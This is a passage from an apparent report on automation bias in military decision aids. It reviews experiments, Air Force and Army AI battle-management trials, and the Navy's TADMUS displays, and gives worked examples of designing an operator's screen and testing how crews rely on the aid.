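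In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury tested how people identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task when given information about the aircraft or a recommendation. Accurate help of either kind made them faster. When the help was wrong, performance dropped less among people who had received only information than among those who had received a recommendation. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated targeting task, where imperfect software did more harm when it recommended engagements than when it only organised the information.

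Researchers have also pooled 18 experiments, most of them with students, that compared different degrees of automation. More automation tended to go with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean it always went with better results and −1 always with worse). It also tended to go with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34), and with worse situation awareness (−0.29). Workload tended to fall as automation increased, but in two experiments it rose.

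Both effects were stronger in the six experiments that compared help with understanding against help with choosing. The correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over by hand. Only nine of the 18 experiments tested a takeover, so the second correlation is based on very few results. Even so, the pattern suggests that people who choose the action themselves keep track of the situation and can therefore carry on when the software stops. These experiments are better evidence on whether software should recommend anything than on whether it should offer three options or one.

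Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler ones. Their objection is a good reason to test each setting at the captain's own post, but a danger that has appeared in several laboratories still deserves attention.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots tracked a moving target and monitored instruments while also finding, identifying and firing at enemy targets. They tracked more accurately when a computer did part or all of the targeting than when they did it all by hand. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the enemy target, which freed some of the pilot's attention, but the pilot still decided whether to release the weapon.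 A NASA-funded experiment found no such gain in spare attention when the software only prompted people and left them to respond.

### The same task with and without an aid

That experiment is the first in Skitka's report and used the flight task described earlier. Over eight short flights, 80 students each faced 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had the automated monitor, and the others had only the instruments. The monitor was right about 88 events, failed to report six and was wrong about another six.

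Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84. The small difference in the totals conceals larger ones:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

When the aid was silent, the students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while those without it missed 0.18. (Elsewhere the report puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses in six implies 59 per cent.) The aid did not improve their tracking, and they found the work just as hard. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, stresses that unaided students outperformed those with an aid. In the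 NASA report's figures, they did so on the events that the aid got wrong but not overall.

These averages give a rough estimate of how reliable the aid had to be. The students made about 0.13 more correct responses for each event the aid got right, and about 0.52 fewer for each event it got wrong or missed. The gains and losses would balance if the aid failed on about one event in five. If it failed more often, the students would have done better without it, unless they had learned to trust it less. This estimate treats every event as equally important. If missing one intruder does as much harm as ten slow responses, the captain's aid has to be far more reliable.

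A second person does not necessarily solve the problem. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made no fewer omission or commission errors than 48 students working alone. The second student in each pair also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. A sergeant who assists the captain while running two radios may be no better able to catch what she misses.

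### The Air Force trials of 2025

In 2025, the US Air Force tested decision aids with battle managers in three trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of the battle managers' job.

American and Canadian personnel took part in the first trial, in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The software helped them decide what to do about something on the map, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. The crews worked through a combat scenario unaided and then similar ones with the software. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* quotes the colonel in charge as saying that average decision time fell sevenfold, that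 the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and that its errors were "on par with human error". Since the crews always worked unaided first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

The second trial, in July, involved a task similar to the captain's, choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. Six company teams and one military team took part. The teams watched crews work without software before building their own software. This is a start on cognitive task analysis, but observation alone does not reveal why a person made a choice. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, and matched their accuracy. It adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the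 share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the trials, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. In an example he gives in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. That plan would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the sensor's limits, and a junior battle manager is less likely to know them than an experienced one.

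Estimates of how much faster the software was in this trial depend on what is counted. Claude's times imply that it delivered a set of plans 120 times as fast, while Breaking Defense calculates a figure of 400 times per plan. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes a colonel who put the gain at sixteenfold. None of these figures includes the time a person would need to find the plan with the wrong sensor.

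In the third trial, in September, American, British and Canadian personnel competed with software at producing whole courses of action. As mentioned earlier, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the people's. The tool took under a minute, and the people took about 19 minutes. Henley does not give an average for all the tools, so this compares the best software with typical human performance. The organisers saw no hallucinations (confident but false output), but the software did not have to handle live weather data, because people announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

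Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, qualified its results further in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The best tool was given prepared data, while the human participants were deliberately made to work outside their normal training, under stress, with unclassified substitutes for the data they knew. The participants also had to remember about 20 pages of new material, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out.

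These qualifications make the human score of 48 per cent a poor guide to what trained staff can do with familiar equipment. They matter less to a unit that expects to face unfamiliar problems in a hurry, because the organisers set out to create those conditions. All the results come from the Air Force organisations that ran the trials or from officers involved in them. The published figures do not show how many bad machine plans the operators caught, which matters more to the captain's unit than speed. One participant, a first lieutenant, described some of the output as "80% solutions", which is encouraging only if the operator can find what is missing or wrong.

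The Air Force continued its experiments in May 2026 with a larger trial that combined several of the tools. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends again showed faster decisions but that analysis was still under way. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) notes that air battle managers have to prepare information for space and cyber operations they have no authority to order. If a tool ranks such an operation first, the captain cannot order it. In July, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), teams built more tools to recommend actions against targets. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected workload data there, but it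 gives no figures.

The US Army tried out its own planning aid, the language-model prototype COA-GPT, in the same month at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California, from 17 to 29 July. Leaders can sketch on a shared map to show the software what they want, which may convey a commander's intent more precisely than a typed request. The Army laboratory that develops COA-GPT said on DVIDS, the military's media service, that the tool could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, but it gave no results for speed or errors. The laboratory still calls the tool an experimental testbed and plans to study which skills planners will need when software drafts the plans.

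### Three hundred options for each problem

In the second Air Force trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds per option, a battle manager would need about 50 minutes to read the options for one problem. The human staff in that trial wrote three plans in about 16 minutes. The captain has two minutes, which is enough time to read 12 options but not to think about them.

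Ten seconds is also optimistic. It is enough time to read "southern pair, nine minutes, 31 minutes of spare fuel" but not to find a hidden mistake. As War on the Rocks points out, reviewing a polished plan at machine speed is a different mental task from building one. A reviewer first has to discover the assumptions that an officer who built the plan would already know.

Software therefore has to discard most of what it generates. According to Collins, the two tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. If the captain sees only the top three, she can read them in 30 seconds, but the software has already made most of the choice by discarding the other 297.

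Showing the operator three options instead of one protects her less than it seems to, because all three may contain the same error. Software that ignores cloud, for example, will repeat that mistake every time, and all three options may use the same infrared weapon. If 30 per cent of options were invalid and the errors were independent, all three would be invalid only about 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Shared errors make this more likely. The designer can reduce the risk by requiring the options to differ in an important way, such as the weapon, aircraft or timing. The software should also merge near-duplicates before ranking the options.

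A filter can also fail because its data is wrong. Suppose the captain's software removes the northern pair because it calculates that the pair cannot reach the tanker. But the tanker has moved and is now only eight minutes away, so the pair needs 5 + 10 + 8 = 23 of its 30 minutes. The captain sees only the southern pair and sends it. It arrives four minutes later than the northern pair would have, after the intruder has bombed the airfield.

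The captain should answer for how well she chose among the options she could see, but not for the rejection of the northern pair, which she never had the chance to consider. The integrator answers for letting the filter use an old position, and the commander answers for approving a rule that could remove a pair without notice. The captain would bear some responsibility for the rejection if the screen had shown "northern pair removed: fuel" and she had had time to ask the tanker where it was. Showing a one-line reason for each important removal therefore gives her more control and more responsibility.

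The commander should approve different kinds of filter separately. A rule that removes aircraft with no missiles left needs little supervision, as long as the missile count is current. A rule that removes options for being "too risky" sets the commander's tolerance for risk, so he, not a programmer, should choose the threshold. Filters at the noticing stage need the most care. The captain may still find a good option if the software hides a bad one, but none of her options will deal with an intruder that it has hidden from her.

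The tester also has to check the options the filter removes. One way is to draw some at random and ask experienced battle managers whether any was better than the three on the screen. If they find none among 100, the share of better options could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is about nine of the 297 options removed on each problem. Finding none among 1,000 would lower that limit to about one per problem. Reviewing 1,000 options at a minute each would take experts about 17 hours, so the tester has to do it before the unit adopts the software and again whenever someone changes the ranking.

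## Designing what the operator sees

Once the commander has approved what the software may filter out, the integrator decides how to display the rest. This is hard for the lieutenant's post because she has 20 seconds and her radio call takes 15 of them. Anything else she reads or presses has to fit around the call, so each feature of the screen needs a purpose and a measurement of how long it takes to use.

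### Judging before seeing the advice

The screen can show the "hostile" label at once, after a few seconds, or only once the lieutenant has entered her own view. Seeing the label first may affect how she reads everything else, which is the reason to delay it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe an early simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

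A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people chose ingredients to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Those who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice immediately with an explanation. But they disliked the designs that reduced this error most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can increase mental effort and harm performance.

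Deciding first may also make people rely on an aid less without helping them judge when to rely on it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing increased it.

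The captain with two minutes to choose a pair of fighters could spend ten seconds recording her choice before the software shows its own, and her unit could test whether this helps. But even five seconds is a quarter of the lieutenant's time. A quicker option for her is to show each aircraft's path and transponder status from the moment it appears, so that she may have formed a view before the aid labels the aircraft.

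### What to put in place of "91 per cent"

Telling people how reliable an aid is can help them use it. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied an aid that queried a transponder and returned "unknown" if no reply came. An "unknown" could therefore be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The 24 participants adjusted better to the aid's reliability when the researchers had told them how reliable it was.

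Showing operators how an aid's confidence changes with the situation can also help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates of the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability.

Both findings assume that the displayed figure is true. To replace the lieutenant's raw score of 91, the tester could collect the trial labels that scored between 85 and 95 and count how many were right. If 28 of 40 were right, the observed rate would be 70 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 82 per cent. Estimating it to within five points would take about 320 labels. The lieutenant can read "Right in 28 of 40 trials" in a second or two and learn more from it than from "91 per cent", including how little testing supports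 the figure.

The count also changes with conditions. About 27 of every 100 alarms from the detector described earlier are right on a quiet night, and about 95 are right during a raid. The screen could show the figure for current conditions, but somebody has to change it when a raid begins, because a lieutenant who still sees "27 in 100" may dismiss an alarm about a real bomber. The screen should therefore also show who chose the setting and how long ago.

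### The Navy's TADMUS displays

The US Navy began its programme on tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the screen the programme produced for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who direct the fight together.

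They first studied how such officers work. In about 87 per cent of the exchanges they analysed about assessing a situation, the officers matched events to past experience. In another 12 per cent, the officers built a story to explain facts that did not fit. In simulations, officers using existing equipment confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and kept their first opinion of a track after new information had contradicted it.

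The new screen had several panels to address these problems. One plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time and replayed its history whenever an officer selected the aircraft, so officers didn't have to remember whether it was descending. Another used bars to show the earliest and latest time for each planned response, such as a radio warning. A panel called "basis for assessment" listed the evidence for and against the current label and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. For example, to call an aircraft a threat, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon, which he could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

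In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain why the screen rarely showed orders. A command display shows the officer what to do, while a status display shows the facts behind that instruction. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work backwards to find out whether the order makes sense. Officers who tried earlier versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

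Eight expert teams tested a prototype in a simulator, each running two scenarios with it and two with only their current equipment. Observers checked every minute and found the teams looking at the prototype in 66 per cent of the checks. The teams identified significantly more of the important contacts with the prototype early and midway through the scenarios, but not late, when Morrison and colleagues think the threats may have become obvious. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing sensor readings to one another by voice. They issued about as many warnings with the prototype as without it. They rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5, but found the panels that were mostly text harder to use, especially the list of alerts.

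The results support putting history and evidence on one screen, but the test covered the whole prototype at once, so it could not show which panel helped. The prototype's designers also ran the test, and the published results do not show what happened when the screen's own threat assessment was wrong. Morrison and colleagues thought less experienced officers might benefit more, but they tested only experts. A later paper by Johnston, Paris and Smith, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, set out plans to study the displays and training together.

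### Showing a plan, its reasons and its expected result

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned similar ideas into a general model for software that proposes plans. At the first level, the screen shows the proposed plan, such as "send the southern pair". The second level adds the reasoning: "The northern pair is five minutes short of fuel." The third adds the expected result and its uncertainty: "Arrives in nine minutes with 31 minutes of spare fuel, if the tanker has not moved."

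In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels on people who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. The software ranked two plans for each mission, and its first choice was sometimes wrong. People chose better when the screen showed more information, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. In the Army's experiments, people accepted more correct plans and rejected more incorrect ones when the software showed more information, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems.

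*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar gains in user tests of this system and of a robot that accompanies infantry. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, found that extra detail increased people's trust only up to a point, and that adding information about uncertainty did not increase it further. This may be appropriate, since uncertainty should sometimes make people trust an aid less. In another Army experiment, people's understanding of the situation did not differ significantly between displays.

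Directing vehicles is closer to the captain's work than to the lieutenant's. The benefit also depends on the screen showing the fact that exposes the error. The captain can ask where the tanker is if she sees that the plan relies on its position, but an explanation such as "selected for best overall effectiveness" gives her nothing to check.

### Why explanations often fail

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, most of whom solved mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze, because people otherwise had little reason to read them. At 240 words a minute, the lieutenant would need 15 seconds to read a 60-word explanation of the "hostile" label, but only about one second to read "charter flight due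 here now".

Even a quick check may not help someone who defers to the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person does not look at contrary evidence that is easy to find, from strong automation bias, in which she sees it and follows the aid anyway. Moving the flight plan onto the main screen can help with weak bias. For strong bias, they propose software that asks the user questions about her decision or shows her facts that would undermine the recommendation. They argue for these tools on philosophical grounds and do not test them.

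Language models can write wrong explanations that read as well as right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the answers were no more accurate.

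The participants were civilians answering questions at a desk, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a battery. But the lieutenant has less time than they did to find a false sentence, which is a good reason to keep generated explanations off her screen. An intelligence sergeant who uses a language model to summarise reports has more time. His screen could link each claim to the report it came from, show that report's age, and mark any claim that has no source report.

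*AI Watchdog* cites research in which people judged claims better when the software asked them a question than when it explained the answer. The lieutenant's screen could show a question such as "Charter flight due here now. Same aircraft?", but this would help only if she could answer it in time.

The operator also needs to see the prompt rarely enough that she keeps reading it. If the detector raises 67 alarms on a quiet night, a five-second prompt on each would take more than five and a half minutes. If the prompt appeared only when the evidence conflicted, say ten times, it would take 50 seconds. But she may then learn to treat the absence of a prompt as proof that the label is right. If the fault log isn't connected, the software will not detect the conflict, and she will see no prompt in the one case where she most needs it.

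### Missing and old data

"No transponder reply" can mean that the aircraft did not reply, that the battery has not yet queried it, or that the battery's own receiver is broken. Only the first is evidence about the aircraft, so the screen should show a different message for each case.

The TADMUS prototype marked each fact about a track as fitting a threat, not fitting one, or unknown. Hutchins and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Army intelligence analysts were less likely to favour their first theory when a display explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions. The designers also showed how old an alert was rather than when it arrived, because officers wanted to know its age and would otherwise have had to calculate it.

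When a feed passes the age limit in the specification, the software can mark the data as old, stop using it, or withdraw any label that depended on it. Marking takes the least time, but the lieutenant then has to work out whether the label is still sound. A label that reads "calculated without flight plans" spares her that work. An instructor can test the design by freezing one feed during an exercise without telling the crew and timing how long they take to notice.

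### When an alert should interrupt

An alert can make a sound and take over part of the screen, or it can just change a symbol. The integrator should reserve interruptions for events the lieutenant must act on before she would normally look at the screen again, such as a new aircraft two minutes from the depot. For a routine change of course, changing the symbol is enough.

Frequent alerts cause trouble even if each one is accurate. *Who Does What?* notes that doctors suffer from "alert fatigue" and stop paying attention to warnings. Sixty-seven alarms over a twelve-hour shift is about one every 11 minutes, which is probably tolerable. If the software also sounded an alarm whenever one of 30 aircraft changed height, the operator would soon turn the sound down.

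The Navy's designers placed their panels side by side so that no window could cover important data. They also put a row of buttons for the most urgent tracks along the bottom. The buttons changed places as priorities changed, which drew the officers' attention away from a single track. This movement could also make the lieutenant press the wrong button, so buttons should not move while her hand is near them.

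The test for omission errors is to send an unlabelled cruise missile across the edge of the operator's screen while she is dealing with a labelled aircraft. If she finds the missile only when the aid sounds an alert, she is relying on the aid to notice everything.

### Rejecting a label and giving a reason

"Hostile" and "not hostile" should take the same number of presses, with neither selected in advance. The lieutenant can give her reason after the decision by tapping "flight plan", "radio", "behaviour", "another unit" or "other". This takes about two seconds, which don't count against the 20 she has to decide. The screen should ask for a reason whether she accepts or rejects the label.

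When an operator rejects one of the software's assessments, the rest of the screen also has to change. Officers who tested the TADMUS prototype asked to be able to override its threat assessments and priorities. Morrison and colleagues thought this was because officers use one conclusion as a step towards the next. If the lieutenant decides that an aircraft is a transport but the software still ranks it as the greatest threat, the ranking will distract her from the real threat.

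Reason codes can become meaningless if operators choose them out of habit. If nine rejections in ten carry the first code on the list, the integrator should change the order. If the new first code then becomes the most common, operators are pressing whatever is at the top.

Firing should be a separate action from accepting the label. On the lieutenant's current screen, one keystroke does both, so a slip can launch a missile. Pressing another key would take her about a second.

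### Gloves, sunlight, darkness and noise

A gloved fingertip covers more of a touchscreen than a bare one and makes it harder to feel where a button's edge is. The integrator should therefore test the screen with the largest gloves the unit issues, both wet and dry, and keep a gap between buttons with opposite effects. Physical keys are easier to find by touch, but the integrator cannot rearrange them with a software update.

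The TADMUS screen showed older data in grey. That suits a dark room in a ship, but sunlight washes out pale colours, so in a vehicle with an open hatch the grey text could disappear and old data would look like missing data. Showing the data's age as a number is safer. About one in twelve men of northern European descent has trouble telling red from green, so a hostile symbol needs its own shape as well as its own colour, as the Navy's hostile symbol had.

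At night a bright screen can spoil the operator's vision, which may take half an hour to recover fully. Night-vision goggles amplify red and near-infrared light, so a red warning can wash out the image. The integrator has to check the screen through the goggles the crew will wear.

An urgent alert needs a visible signal as well as a sound, because a generator or outgoing fire can drown out an alarm. The sound should stop while the lieutenant is listening for a friendly pilot to answer her call, because it can drown out the reply.

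### What the Army learned from its headset

The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset made by Microsoft, showed infantry soldiers night-vision images, a compass and a map application. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a 2022 trial at Fort Bragg. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment, as well as live firing by day and night.

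The company did better on its missions with the existing equipment than with the headset. On a range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and took longer to engage them. Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe, one of the things a device meant to improve awareness should have helped with. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, dizziness, eyestrain or nausea. Of those who felt discomfort, more than 80 per cent had symptoms within three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

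The comparison was not entirely fair, because one company carried out only three missions and its soldiers knew their old equipment well. Practice might have made them faster with the headset, but it would not have fixed the narrow view or the poor image in low light.

The Army had also not clearly defined in advance what level of soldier acceptance would be good enough for the programme, according to the Pentagon's inspector general (Nextgov, *DOD IG says Army could waste nearly $22 billion*, 2022). Without a defined level, a programme office can treat each bad trial as a reason to build another version.

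Microsoft made another version, which the Army tried with two squads in August 2024. DOT&E later reported that the Army had cancelled the operational assessment planned for April 2025 and stopped work on the headset. The Government Accountability Office has since called nearly 10,000 of the headsets obsolete, according to Army Times (2026). Task & Purpose puts the total spent at about $1.8 billion. It also quotes an official from the inspector general's office who blamed fast-moving requirements for pushing the programme towards immature technology.

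The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) describes Anduril glasses that Army Rangers tried this summer. The display weighs about 110 grams, and Anduril says some functions that once took 21 button presses now take two. An Anduril executive said the first design was not the right solution for night use. Testing of a redesigned version is due to start in late January or early February.

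A competitor, Rivet, has delivered 70 prototypes, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). Rivet eventually wants soldiers to give drones spoken orders in ordinary language. The weight, button presses and deliveries are company figures and don't measure whether soldiers identify people more accurately. Before a unit puts "hostile" labels on such glasses, it should repeat the 2022 comparison with existing equipment. The new test should include wrong labels and run for longer than the three hours within which most sufferers became unwell.

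### One screen, before and after

In the invented case, the lieutenant's original screen shows "HOSTILE 91%" in flashing red. A large "accept" button is already selected, and pressing it fires. To reject the label, she has to open a menu and type a reason. The flight plans are on another page, with no indication that they stopped updating ten minutes ago. Below the label, a language model has written that the aircraft "shows a consistent pattern of hostile behaviour".

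The integrator restores the flight-plan feed, connects the air traffic fault log she left out before, and replaces the panel:

| Part of the panel | What the lieutenant sees |
|---|---|
| Label | Possible hostile. About 27 in 100 such labels are right on quiet nights. Intelligence officer set "quiet" 50 minutes ago |
| For | Descending towards the depot; did not answer the transponder query |
| Against | Charter flight due here now (plan 40 seconds old); its crew reported an electrical fault 10 minutes ago |
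| Unknown | No answer yet to radio call; neighbouring battery not asked |
| Known weakness | Called 4 of 6 friendly aircraft with broken transponders hostile |
| Controls | "Hostile" and "not hostile", equal in size; "fire" is separate |

Each change should prevent a particular mistake, so each needs its own test:

| Change | Mistake it should prevent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's path appears before the label | The label decides how she reads the path | Show wrong and right labels with and without the delay, and count both kinds of error |
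| A trial count replaces the score | She takes 91 for a probability | Ask how many of 100 such labels are right, and compare her answer with the trials |
| Evidence against stands beside evidence for | She fires without seeing the fault report | Add a fault report to some recorded tracks and see whether her decisions change |
| Every feed shows its age | She trusts an old flight plan | Freeze the feed and time how long she takes to notice |
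| Only urgent events interrupt | She misses an unlabelled missile | Send one while she is dealing with another track |
| Both answers take one press | She agrees because it is easier | Compare acceptances of the same tracks on the old and new controls |
| "Fire" has its own button | A slip launches a missile | Have crews make 300 presses in gloves, in the dark |
| No generated paragraph | She believes a fluent false reason | Show half the crews a false paragraph and compare their decisions |

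If the crews make no slips in 300 presses, the true slip rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, which may be too high for a button that fires missiles. The integrator might then add a physical cover to the button.

The new panel fits the time available if the lieutenant can read it during her call. She spends two seconds on the label, starts the 15-second call, reads the evidence while she waits, and presses a button a second after the call ends. This takes 18 seconds, or 19 if she fires. Comparing the flight plan by hand used to take 12 seconds alone. But she may find it hard to read and listen at once, so the tester should check that she still hears a faint reply.

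Finally, the tester compares the two screens on the same recorded tracks. Suppose lieutenants accept 60 per cent of wrong labels on the old screen and 25 per cent on the new one, but reject 5 per cent of right labels on the old screen and 20 per cent on the new one. On the quiet night, with 49 wrong alarms and 18 right ones, lieutenants using the new screen would accept about 12 wrong alarms instead of 29 and reject about four right ones instead of one. During the raid, with 25 wrong alarms and 450 right ones, they would accept about six wrong alarms instead of 15 but reject 90 right ones instead of about 23. The colonel could reasonably adopt the new screen for quiet nights and send it back for more work before using it in a raid.

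## Training operators and testing how they rely on the aid

When comparing the lieutenant's old and new screens, the tester counted people's decisions rather than the aid's correct answers. He could not have got that count by testing the model alone. Suppose an aid labels 90 of 100 aircraft correctly. A crew that accepts every label will also be right 90 times. A crew that accepts 95 per cent of the right labels and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones will be right about 92 times. If it still rejects 60 per cent of the wrong labels but accepts only 80 per cent of the right ones, it will be right 78 times, 12 fewer than if it had accepted every label.

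For a choice between two labels, the calculation is:

share of final decisions that are right = (share of labels that are right × share of right labels accepted) + (share of labels that are wrong × share of wrong labels rejected)

Testing the model shows only how often its labels are right. How well the aid works in use also depends on the operators, and adding a person does not always help. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

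### Running the test

The tester runs the aid on recorded tracks whose true identities he knows and keeps the labels it produces, including the mistakes. If there are too few mistakes to measure, he adds more of the kind the aid makes, such as "hostile" for a friendly transport with a broken transponder. He avoids absurd mistakes because operators would catch them too easily.

For each track, the lieutenant first sees the evidence without the label and records her judgement. She then sees the label and records a final decision within the time limit she has at her post. The tester does not tell her whether she was right until the session ends, because she might otherwise work out which labels he altered.

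The operator's first judgement, made before she sees the aid's label, shows whether the aid misled her or whether she would have made the same mistake alone. But recording it may make her agree with the aid less often, as happened with the veterinary radiologists. If the real screen shows the label at once, the tester should also run some tracks that way, and some with no label. The test should also include threats that the aid fails to flag, to check for omission errors.

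Choosing how many wrong labels to include in a test is difficult. If the aid is right 98 times in 100, the tester would need 10,000 tracks to collect 200 mistakes. Making half the labels wrong would reduce that to 400 tracks, but the lieutenants might soon stop trusting the aid. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A session full of mistakes will therefore probably make operators look more careful than they would be after months with a good aid. The tester can check this by planting a few mistakes in ordinary exercises over several weeks.

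He also needs enough wrong labels for a useful estimate. If lieutenants accept 40 of 200 wrong labels, the true rate is probably between about 14 and 26 per cent. If they accept four of 20, it could be from about 6 to 44 per cent. These ranges assume that the decisions are independent, so 200 decisions from ten people give a less precise estimate than 200 from 200 people.

Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, wants the Army to run such experiments at its combat training centres, varying stress, fatigue and tempo. He argues that civilian studies cannot reproduce these conditions. His article contains no new data. A unit could follow his advice with few extra resources by repeating the same tracks at the end of a night exercise.

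### Counting the four outcomes

In an invented trial, 20 lieutenants each judge 20 tracks, which gives 400 decisions. The aid is right on 300 of them and wrong on 100. The lieutenants' first judgements are also right on 300. After seeing the labels, they decide as follows:

| | Label accepted | Label rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 270 | 30 |
| Wrong label | 40 | 60 |

With the aid, the lieutenants make the right final decision 330 times (270 + 60), or 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for either the lieutenants or the aid alone. The 40 wrong labels they accept may be cases of automation bias, and the 30 correct labels they reject may be cases of algorithm aversion.

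The first judgements give more detail. Of the 40 wrong labels that lieutenants accepted, 25 matched mistakes they had already made, and 15 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Correct labels contradicted a lieutenant 75 times, and she changed her mind 45 of those times. The tester can turn these counts into very different rates:

| Decisions he divides by | Automation bias | Algorithm aversion |
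|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 40 ÷ 400 = 10% | 30 ÷ 400 = 7.5% |
| All wrong labels, or all correct labels | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% |
| Only labels that contradicted the first judgement | 15 ÷ 75 = 20% | 30 ÷ 75 = 40% |

If a tester measures automation bias as a share of all wrong labels and aversion as a share of all correct labels, bias looks four times as common as aversion. If he counts only the labels that contradicted a lieutenant's own judgement, aversion looks twice as common as bias. A colonel who wants to know how often lieutenants accept a wrong label needs the first measure of bias, which is 40 per cent. An instructor who wants to know how the aid influences lieutenants needs the second, which is 20 per cent, because it leaves out mistakes they would have made anyway. Dividing by all 400 decisions is the least useful, because the result depends on how many wrong labels the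 tester planted. With 50 wrong labels instead of 100, the bias rate would fall from 10 per cent to 5 even if the lieutenants behaved in exactly the same way.

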